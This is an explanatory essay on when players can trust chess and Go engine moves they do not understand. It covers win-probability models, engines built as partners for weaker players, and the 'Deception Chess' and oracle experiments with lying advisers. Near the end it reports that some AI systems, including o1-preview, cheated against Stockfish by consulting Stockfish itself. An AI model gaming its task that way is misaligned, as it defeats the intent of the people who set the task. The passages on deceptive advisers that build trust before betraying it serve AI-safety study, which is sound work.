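Suppose a player has two choices. A simple move keeps a 50 per cent chance of winning. A sharp move gives 60 per cent, but only if the player follows it with five exact moves, and a single miss lowers the chance to 20 per cent. The engine would find all five, so it correctly prefers the sharp move. A player who finds each one with probability 0.8 finds all five only 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 33 per cent of the time. For that player, the sharp move is worth

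$$0.33 \times 60 + 0.67 \times 20 \approx 33 \text{ per cent}$$

which is far less than the simple move. The result depends heavily on the player's accuracy:

| Chance of finding each move | Chance of finding all five | Value of the sharp move |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 95% | 77% | 51% |
| 90% | 59% | 44% |
| 80% | 33% | 33% |
| 60% | 8% | 23% |

The player needs to find each move about 94 per cent of the time to break even. The length of the line also matters. If the sharp move needed only one exact follow-up, it would be worth 52 per cent to the player with 80 per cent accuracy, and following the engine would be right. If it needed two, it would be worth 46 per cent.

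This calculation assumes that the opponent punishes every miss. If the player is still at 60 per cent after a miss the opponent overlooks, the opponent would have to overlook nearly two out of three misses for the sharp move to do as well as the simple one. A weak opponent might do so.

It also assumes that each follow-up is a separate problem. Often one idea explains all five, and a player who understands it will probably find them all. If the player has an 80 per cent chance of understanding the idea, the sharp move is again worth 52 per cent. A player who can't explain the first move is less likely to understand the idea.

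Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models how hard an engine's principal variation is for players of different strengths. The chance of finding the best move is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\Delta_0}}$$

where *Δ* is the gap between the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn, and *Δ*<sub>0</sub> describes how well the player can tell moves apart. Barthelemy sets it at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. If the gap is half a pawn, the expert finds the best move 99 per cent of the time, the intermediate player 73 per cent and the beginner 62 per cent. Their chances of finding five in a row are 97, 21 and 9 per cent. The sharp move in the example would then be worth 59 per cent to the expert, 28 to the intermediate player and 24 to the beginner.

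Barthelemy applied the model to about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship. In about 64 per cent of them, neither side was ahead by as much as a pawn, and the model rated these positions hardest for experts. This is partly because a level position often has several moves of nearly equal value, and the model counts choosing the second-best as a failure even if it is worse by only a few hundredths of a pawn. Barthelemy also did not check the calculated difficulty against how often players went wrong in these positions.

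Actual mistakes provide better evidence. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess positions with at most six pieces, where a tablebase shows which moves throw away a win or a draw. They analyzed 24.6 million decisions from fast online games and 880,000 from top tournaments. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time left on the clock. When only one move preserved the result, players missed it more often if they had more wrong moves to choose from.

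Even a perfect evaluation can fail to show how hard a position is to play. A tablebase lists two moves as draws even if one is much harder for the opponent to defend against. Deliberately choosing that move is sometimes called speculative play, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that failing to do so could count as a kind of blunder.

A small advantage in the engine's estimate is especially easy to lose. An advantage of one percentage point disappears if the better move requires one extra reply that the player misses one time in ten, losing ten points each time. This is a good reason to accept Shin Jin-seo's view, in Dong-A Ilbo, that a gap of one percentage point shouldn't decide which move to play.

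### Weaker engines, better partners

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tested whether an engine could do better by choosing moves that a weaker partner can follow up. Their strong engine was a small version of Leela Chess Zero, which they estimated at about 3050 Elo, well above any human. The weak partner was Maia, a network trained to imitate human players. They mostly used the version that imitates players rated 1100, who are better than only about a fifth of Lichess players.

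The researchers paired the engines in two kinds of team chess. In the tag-team version, a coin toss before each move decided whether the strong partner or the weak one, Maia, would play it, and the two could not consult. The strong partner therefore had to leave positions Maia could handle, much like a player whose preparation might run out at any moment. In the other version, which human players call hand and brain, the strong partner named a type of piece and Maia chose a move with it.

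The opposing team always consisted of Leela and another Maia. Against it, the researchers tried three new strong partners:

- Tree searched ahead using only Maia's own evaluations and move probabilities.
- In tag-team games, Expector considered every combination of who might play the next two moves, and chose the move with the best average result. In hand and brain, it averaged over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece.
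- Attuned was a copy of Leela with extra training on 10,000 games played by such teams.

The scores below are percentages, with a draw counting as half a win. The last column is for ordinary chess, with no partners.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 |
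| Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0 |

(The figures for Attuned and Expector alone are for their tag-team versions. Elsewhere the paper gives their hand-and-brain scores as 56 and 55.)

All three new engines were much weaker than Leela but made better partners. Weakness alone didn't help, since a second Maia was a terrible partner. In the tag-team games, Expector's moves lowered the win rate by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But the Maia on Expector's team lost only 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. The improvement in Maia's moves was four times as large as the loss from Expector's weaker ones.

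Some of this came from hindering the opponent rather than helping its partner. A version of Expector built only to hinder the opposing Maia scored 62.5 per cent, while one built only to help its own Maia scored 57. A human who wants moves that are easy to follow up should probably expect a result closer to 57, especially against a strong opponent who doesn't fall for tricks.

The hand-and-brain games show how correct advice can hurt. On about a fifth of turns, Leela's choice of piece led Maia to drop its intended move and find Leela's, which saved between 4 and 6 points of win rate. On roughly another fifth, Maia dropped its intended move but put the right piece on the wrong square, which was 1 or 2 points worse than the intended move. Leela's help was still worth having overall, but the benefit was surprisingly small for a superhuman partner, since Maia playing alone scored 40 per cent against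 the team of Leela and Maia.

An engine built to partner one player can do badly with another. The Tree engine built for the 1100-rated Maia scored only 41.5 per cent in tag-team games when the researchers paired it with a Maia that imitates 1900-rated players. They suspect that it took risks to set traps that the stronger Maia on the other team did not fall for. Expector scored 44 per cent with a weakened Stockfish, although that Stockfish was about as strong as the Maia Expector had been built for. Expector did better with models of 23 individual Lichess players, winning clearly with 18 of them, although it was designed only around how players of roughly their rating tend to move.

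Hamade and colleagues tested no human players, and Maia's mistakes may differ from those of a person who has studied a line beforehand. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) had people play hand and brain with an AI partner, but it examined how they switched between the two roles, not whether a weaker engine would have helped them more. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, recommends comparing the human alone, the engine alone and the two together. For this question, researchers would also need to compare different engines as partners.

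Models of human play have since improved. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate Maia networks with a single one that takes the players' skill into account. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, which also imitates how long people think and when they resign. Against opponents rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie adjusted its strength to within 49 Elo points of theirs on average. Maia-3, from *Chessformer* (2026), predicts a move from the position and both players' ratings.

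A model like Maia-3 could fill in the missing numbers in the calculation about the sharp move. Stockfish would identify the five exact moves, and the model would estimate how often a player with a given rating finds each one. The estimates would be rough because Maia-3 learned from blitz games, in which players have only a few minutes.

A simulation of cheating also suggests that one superhuman move may do little for a weak player. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had full-strength Stockfish choose one move, at a random moment, for a version of Stockfish weakened to 1500 Elo. Against an equal opponent, the weak version scored an average of 0.512 with this help and 0.515 without it, practically no difference. One well-timed move, however, raised the score to 0.705. There is little to gain at many points in a game, so the result for random timing doesn't prove that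 the strong moves were too hard to follow up.

### Chances and points

Players who copy an engine also need to know what it is optimized for. AlphaGo was designed to maximize its chance of winning, regardless of the margin of victory, so when it was ahead it could give up points for a little more safety. A student who sees only the move may conclude that it is the right way to play that part of the board, and then lose the same points in an even game.

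Copying such a move can be a mistake even for a player who is ahead. Suppose Black leads by ten points. A normal move keeps the whole lead, while a safe one gives up four points but makes the rest of the game simpler. For simplicity, assume that the change in the margin over the rest of the game follows a bell curve centred on zero. The table shows an invented standard deviation, the typical size of that change, for games between two engines and between two humans.

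| | Lead | Typical change | Black's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines, normal move | 10 points | 4 points | 99.4% |
| Engines, safe move | 6 points | 2 points | 99.9% |
| Humans, normal move | 10 points | 8 points | 89% |
| Humans, safe move | 6 points | 6 points | 84% |

A human would be wrong to copy the engine's safe move, even though it is the right choice for the engine. The move simplifies the position, which helps the human too, but not enough to make up for the smaller lead.

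Simplifying when ahead is often sound. Wu notes that in many strategy games strong players prefer simple options when winning and look for complications when losing. In his third game against KataGo, Shin Jin-seo accepted a small loss to keep the position simple. But a player has to judge how many points simplicity is worth, and AlphaGo's estimate depended on how accurate AlphaGo itself was.

KataGo's developer partly solved this problem by making the engine care about points. If *x* is the final margin and *x*<sub>0</sub> is the margin that KataGo expects when it starts its search, the value it tries to maximise is

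$$\text{sign}(x) + 0.4 \times \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x - x_0}{19}\right)$$

on a full-sized board. The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so one percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. The second term rewards a better margin, but it can never exceed 0.4, and it rises more and more slowly as the margin moves away from the expected one. Finishing four points below expectation costs about 0.053, as much as 2.6 percentage points of winning chance. In the example above, the safe move gains the engine only half a percentage point. AlphaGo would have played it, but an engine with KataGo's formula would keep the four points.

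Wu added the second term partly to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games. For the same purpose, he trained it on some handicap games and on positions that follow poor moves by both sides, which rarely arise in games between strong engines.

Players can also see the expected margin on the screen. If a move raises the win-rate estimate by half a percentage point but loses four points on the board, they can tell that it protects a lead and is not a good local sequence. But the margin still depends on engine-quality play afterwards, so a move that gains half a point on the board may be just as hard to follow up as one that gains a few percentage points of win rate.

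### When the preparation ends

A player who has prepared with an engine can play like one until the opponent makes an unexpected move, as Shin discovered in game 1 against KataGo. In a ChessBase column, the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman warns players to direct their engines instead of being swept along by them. He writes that an engine's evaluation of a position as good is no doubt correct, but it may be little help if the position is chaotic and the opponent tries something the player hasn't analysed, even if that move should lose.

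A position that an engine evaluates as winning can be very hard for a person to win at the board. In a game between Alexander Grischuk and Ding Liren, Black had a winning line that depended on a rook move at the end of a complicated sequence. ChessBase commented that viewers with an engine had no trouble with it, while the players had to find everything themselves without knowing who was better. Neither player was following an engine at that point, but someone who had aimed for this position because an engine evaluated it as winning would have faced the same problem.

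An equal evaluation can be just as misleading. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler analysed a game in which Leela set up a strong, typical structure while Stockfish waited, and the game was drawn after 112 moves. Sadler cautions on his website that Stockfish makes it look easy to wait for so long without a tactical mistake, and that a human would find the defence difficult. A player who copied Stockfish's opening because it led to equality would have to defend for dozens of moves, while the opponent could keep trying to win at little risk.

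Go professionals face a related problem. They now leave more fights unresolved, but Cerioli and colleagues found that human error rates rise in the late middlegame, while those of tournament engines seem to stay low. This hurts a professional's results only if their side is harder to play, because a human opponent has to handle the same position.

Some chess players choose a slightly inferior move to take an opponent out of their preparation and leave them with the harder position to play. TechSpot points out that engine evaluations don't measure how psychologically difficult a decision is for a fallible opponent. Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu won this way with a surprise against the Ruy Lopez at the 2024 Candidates Tournament, but one win can't show how often such choices succeed.

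A player who follows the engine's main line might be worse off if the opponent has memorised the replies. Suppose the main line gives the player a 50 per cent chance of winning against such an opponent. An inferior move gives only 47 per cent against the best four replies, but 60 per cent if the opponent misses any of them. An opponent who finds each reply with probability 0.8 finds all four 41 per cent of the time, so the inferior move gives the player a 0.41 × 47 + 0.59 × 60, or about 55 per cent, chance of winning.

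The player who chose the move has usually studied the position at home, while the opponent has to start thinking with the clock running. But this advantage may last for only one game. Anyone who saw the game can look up the four replies that evening, and against an opponent who remembers them the move is worth 47 per cent again.

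## What can justify trusting a move without understanding it?

Someone who looks up those four replies with an engine will probably accept them without knowing why they are best. This is usually reasonable, because the engine would beat that person almost every time. But some grounds for accepting a move this way are better than others, and some of the best are hard to find outside games.

### When disagreement is a sign of error

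During AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Yudkowsky (2016), who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* that if a player thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, the player should conclude that X is worse than it looked or that Y is better. He compared people who thought they could spot AlphaGo's mistakes to people who think they can find a profitable pattern in share prices just by looking.

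Some invented numbers show why this is sensible. Suppose a strong amateur disagrees with an engine in 1,000 positions and is right in ten of them. The amateur feels sure in nine of those ten, but also in 200 of the other 990, and so is right in only 9 of the 209 positions where they feel sure, or about 4 per cent. A concrete refutation is much better evidence. If the amateur finds a line that seems to refute the engine's move in eight of the ten positions and in only two of the 990, they are right in 80 per cent of the positions where they find one. So the argument is a good reason to distrust an impression, but a player who has found a refutation can still be right to disagree.

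*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, defines the idea more precisely. An engine is epistemically efficient relative to a player if the player can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong. It is instrumentally efficient if its moves serve its goal at least as well as any the player can think of. Both definitions are relative to a particular person and apply only within one domain, such as chess. An efficient engine can still make mistakes, just as a share price can turn out to be far too high even though hardly anyone can reliably tell beforehand which prices are too high or too low.

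A companion article, Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, contrasts chess engines from 1985 and 2015. A decent amateur could beat the older engine and might notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. An ordinary player can't find any such habit in the newer one. Without help from another machine, the player can explain its moves only by saying that they probably lead to a win. The article suggests imagining a time machine that looks at every possible future and picks a move that wins.

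### Where the argument stops

Yudkowsky wrote his essay after game 2 and had to qualify it after AlphaGo lost game 4. He concluded that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", playing many moves that only looked stupid and a few that really were. If so, deferring to the engine is still right on average, but a spectator can't tell whether a particular stupid-looking move is a mistake.

He thought chess engines had passed this stage years earlier, so that even the best human could not see a flaw in their play. Arbital's article limits the claim to ordinary players, as opposed to grandmasters with hours to think. That limit was justified, because a strong player who recognises a fortress knows that Stockfish's score is too high. Stockfish is therefore not epistemically efficient relative to that player in blocked positions. It may still be instrumentally efficient there, since the player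 can know that the score is wrong without having a better move.

KataGo's trouble with rings is a clearer exception, because an amateur who knows about it can predict the error and exploit it. A program can be superhuman at Go without predicting its own errors better than humans can, or correcting the ones it can predict. KataGo's network returns the same estimate for a position however many games it has lost from there, unless someone trains it further. One reader of Arbital's article offered a proof that a superintelligent program would have no such weaknesses because it would have both abilities, and that may be right.

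Another reader objected that few arguments about AI depend on efficiency, since people usually have in mind systems that are better than humans in some ways and worse in others. A reply in the same discussion accepted that the assumption of efficiency is often stronger than the conclusion requires. A chess player at home, for example, needs only a good reason to think that the engine is right more often than the player is in positions of this kind.

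A move's efficiency is also always relative to the engine's aim. If a player wants to learn how to win by ten points, efficiency is no reason to follow a move that protects a half-point win. Nor is it a reason to follow a move that works only with engine-quality play afterwards.

### Four checks and their blind spots

Yudkowsky imagined showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the 11th century. They might see how evaporating water could cool a house, because sweat cools the body in a similar way, but they would reject the air conditioner as an arbitrary diagram unless they had other reasons to trust its designers. Players who don't understand a move also need other reasons to trust it, and they can get them in at least four ways.

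The most obvious justification is the engine's track record. A weak engine loses, so its record is a reliable way to detect the weakness. The record is much weaker evidence about rare failures. After 1,000 pieces of good advice and no bad ones, a failure rate as high as 0.3 per cent is still consistent with the record at the usual 95 per cent level. Even that figure assumes that the next position resembles the earlier ones. KataGo had an excellent record for more than three years before researchers steered it into a kind of position it handled badly. Arbital gives a similar example from finance, in which someone makes steady money selling options until one of them wipes out all the gains.

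A track record is least useful when the adviser may be hostile. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) propose training two kinds of chess adviser, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose, without telling the player which is which. They explain the difficulty with a game in which one door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and hears the adviser's suggestion before opening each.

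Suppose the great prize is worth 10 and the other is worth 2. A friendly adviser points to the great prize first. A hostile one has no reason to do the same, because it would give away 10 for the chance to deny the player 2. So a player who finds the great prize can trust the second suggestion.

Now suppose there is also a door with a trap that makes the player lose 100, but only if it is the second door opened. The hostile adviser can give away the great prize first and make up for it with the trap, so its first suggestion looks the same as a friendly adviser's. That good suggestion therefore doesn't make it more likely that the adviser is friendly. The player would gain 2 or lose 100 by following the second suggestion, so following it is worthwhile only if the probability that the adviser is friendly is over 98 per cent.

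A second, independently trained engine is a good check for accidents such as Deep Blue's random rook move, or a search that stopped too early. Its agreement is stronger evidence when the two engines tend to make different mistakes. If each is wrong in one position out of 100 and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in one out of 10,000. If they share half their errors, that rises to one out of 200. Go engines from different teams did share a blind spot, so the second figure is the safer guide to unusual positions.

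Playing the line out catches tactical errors but helps much less with quiet moves. It also catches only errors in positions that someone thinks to test, and Kramnik's team did not test the right position for long enough before he played Leko.

Finally, players can look at the result of the game. The result can expose an error that every engine shares, but a player's own games are too few to reveal a small improvement, such as the one from TD-Gammon's opening move in backgammon.

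### Advisers who lie

In 2023 a few chess players tried to find out what happens when some of the advice is deliberately bad. The idea came from Yudkowsky, who wanted to know whether people could let AI systems they cannot trust do research on AI alignment, the problem of making such systems do what people intend. *Lying to chess players for alignment* (Zane, 2023) turned the idea into an experiment on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI and human reasoning.

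A weak player would face an opponent who was normally too strong for them, with help from three advisers stronger than the opponent. Only one adviser would really try to help, while the other two would try to make the player lose. Roles were assigned at random, and the player was not told who had which. The advisers could not use engines, because they had to explain their own reasoning or invent some.

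Several people pointed out that the player could expose the liars by having advisers who disagreed about a move play on from the position after it and see who won. One reader suggested that the advisers play full games against each other at every turn, with the player copying the winner's move. Liars could then win the player's trust only by finding good moves. Zane banned this, because nobody can test a plan for advanced AI in another galaxy before trying it in ours. Another reader doubted that the ban could work, because advisers are already playing out a line when one says that a rook move loses a piece and another replies that it wins the queen two moves later.

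The organisers managed two games.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, roughly 800–900 on the US rating scale | Max, new to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, a Chess.com program | Komodo 10, a weaker version |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 on the US scale | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Result | Win for Alex | Loss for Max |
| Did the player identify the honest adviser? | No | Yes, after the game |

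*Deception Chess* (2023), Zane's report on the first game, puts the opponent's real strength at 1200 to 1300. By the usual rating formula, Alex playing alone would have scored about 9 per cent against it. The win is less impressive than that figure suggests, because the program gave away material in the opening and later collapsed.

One of the two liars in game 1, Adam, suggested a pawn advance on move 17 that was White's first big mistake. Zane, the honest adviser, did not object, because he had overlooked Black's best answer. The other liar, aphyer, planned to give almost entirely good advice, build up trust, and betray Alex later, which is the strategy that makes the trapdoor game dangerous. He thinks he might well have succeeded if the opponent had lasted another 15 moves.

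On move 21 Zane wanted to put the queen on d5. Aphyer also liked the move, but he argued against it by making up a danger that the queen would get trapped, and hinted that the move was Zane's plot. Alex believed him and played something quieter. When they checked with an engine afterwards, they found that the queen really could have got into trouble, so the lie had saved Alex from what may have been a losing blunder.

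By the end, Alex was 70 per cent sure that aphyer was the honest one. He said he had concentrated on judging the moves rather than testing the advisers. He treated agreement among all three as a strong signal and avoided anything that looked risky. He found it much easier to evaluate moves than to come up with them, and often recognised a suggestion as good although he would never have thought of it. He doubted this approach would still work with a larger gap in skill.

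An experienced player who replied to Zane's proposal gave a reason for that doubt. When this player shows students three moves and asks which is best, the students compare the three carefully and miss a fourth that gives immediate checkmate. A liar can exploit this habit by suggesting only weak moves, so that someone who correctly picks the best of them may still play badly.

In game 2 the gap was larger and the liars did better. The advisers could discuss only a move or two ahead with Max, so they argued from general principles, and the honest adviser, Conor, struggled to show that his were the relevant ones. On move 22, with time running short, a liar called Blake told Max to capture a rook. Conor insisted this was a horrible blunder. Max took the rook, lost his queen, and was checkmated 12 moves later.

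Afterwards Max was sure that Blake had lied, though losing a queen on Blake's advice may have helped him decide. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but once he knew, he correctly identified the other with 90 per cent confidence. Max lost even though he identified both liars afterwards, and the winner had trusted one of them.

Max also misread chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one his advisers had suggested. Zane thought this made the game a poorer test. One reader replied that people who take advice on AI will also be confused and short of time, and that good advisers have to allow for it. That is a fair point about realism, but Max's mistakes still make it harder to tell how much of the damage came from the lies.

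One win in two games is compatible with almost any underlying success rate, from about 1 to 99 per cent. The experiment also had no comparison games with three honest advisers or with none. *Deception chess*, a recruitment post on Chess.com, reported that few people had signed up, especially players good enough to advise. Two related projects would have needed less time. *Suggestions for chess puzzles* asked for single positions with one clearly best move, preferably a quiet one because players can check tactical solutions too easily. *AI debate* invited readers to judge a written argument between two imaginary AIs about a position. Zane later wrote that he wasn't sure how much praise the experiment deserved, since he never got beyond two games.

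### What games have that other fields lack

Players who defer to an ordinary engine have six advantages. Everyone agrees on the aim of the game, and results are quick and indisputable. Players can repeat a position as often as they like, compare rival engines, and usually lose little if the advice is bad. The engine also has no aim beyond the game. The most detailed comparisons of games with the wider world mainly concern advice from future AI systems, but their arguments apply to medicine, policy and research in general.

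An agreed aim can help justify trusting a move without understanding it. In medicine and politics, people's aims can differ. A patient may prefer a shorter life with less pain, and voters disagree about what a tax is for, so even an adviser who predicts the effects of a treatment or a tax perfectly can't settle which one to choose. Deferring to a forecast is therefore easier to justify than deferring to a plan. Arbital makes a similar distinction for markets. People have good reason to respect the market price of a share, but nobody has found a way to make a market design a nuclear reactor so well that no engineer could improve on it. Investors may also know for years that a chief executive is bad for a company but have no way to profit by correcting the error, so the share price may jump when the company dismisses him.

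Some research has an aim as clear as checkmate. Miller and colleagues describe an adviser who suggests inputs to a player trying to maximize a mathematical function. If the player can easily calculate the output, a hostile adviser can do no harm beyond wasting a little time. Much the same is true of a mathematical proof that a computer can check, but not of a suggestion about which problem is worth ten years of work.

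Fast, clear results can justify trusting a move without understanding it. A backgammon program can quickly play 10,000 games to test a move. Doctors can also test treatments they don't understand, but more slowly. If a new drug raised survival from 80 to 82 per cent, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the results might take years. Policies are harder to test, because a country that changes its pension system can't observe what would have happened otherwise.

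A clear test may also miss the fault that matters. Miller and colleagues imagine an adviser helping to design a cheap bridge, which then has to survive certain stresses in a simulation. A hostile adviser would look for changes that seem beneficial but leave a hidden flaw. An honest adviser could leave such a flaw by accident if the simulation left out a kind of stress. In both cases, the bridge would pass the simulation.

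**Free repetition** is the condition that Zane thought was missing from the real world, so he banned trial games. His galaxy example fits a plan that could end in disaster on the first try, but it fits medicine and most research much less well. Doctors can give the same drug to thousands of patients and stop if it does harm, and researchers can repeat an experiment in another laboratory. One reader of Zane's report argued that just learning which advice looks good in hindsight would speed up research enormously. The ban was right for the case that interested Zane, but it makes his experiment a poor guide to advice that people can try on a small scale.

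A patient can get a second opinion, and governments can consult several experts or AI systems. As with Go engines, agreement among advisers is stronger evidence the more independently they reached it. Doctors who trained on the same textbook can share its errors, and so can language models that learned from much of the same text.

Disagreement between advisers is useful only if somebody can settle it. Miller and colleagues suggest letting a friendly and a hostile adviser debate in front of the player. But Max heard such a debate on move 22, and the adviser who was right failed to persuade him. Playing the next few moves on a board could have settled the argument in a minute, had Conor been allowed to do it, but an argument about interest rates can't be settled that way.

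**Small stakes.** People with little to lose can follow advice they barely trust. Suppose one of ten doors hides a prize and the other nine hide nothing. A player who guesses has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Miller and colleagues point out that the player should therefore follow an adviser who knows where the prize is if the adviser is more than 10 per cent likely to be friendly. For the same reason, a chess player in a hopeless position should listen even to an adviser who is probably lying. A patient who has run out of treatments may be in a similar situation. But a healthy person considering a preventive drug has a lot to lose, as does a government whose present policy works tolerably well, so the trapdoor game is a better model for them.

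**No other aim.** Stockfish can be wrong about a position, but it has nothing to gain from misleading anyone, and it can only recommend legal moves. More general AI systems have a wider choice of methods. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports on researchers who had such systems play chess against Stockfish. Some of the systems cheated, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which sought help from Stockfish itself. They were apparently pursuing the aim they had been given, but in a way a human opponent would not accept. An AI system that gives policy advice could meet its stated target in an equally unwelcome way. Human advisers can also have other aims, such as keeping a client or selling a drug.

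Good advice becomes less useful if the player even suspects that the adviser has another aim. Miller and colleagues note that a hostile adviser can say anything a friendly one can, so the friendly adviser may have to recommend moves that both are strong and look strong to the player. Zane ran into this problem on move 30 of the first game, when he recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler ending that he thought was winning. Everyone was suspicious of a sacrifice, and Alex played something else. Zane wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about moves that looked suspicious, even when he thought they were right.
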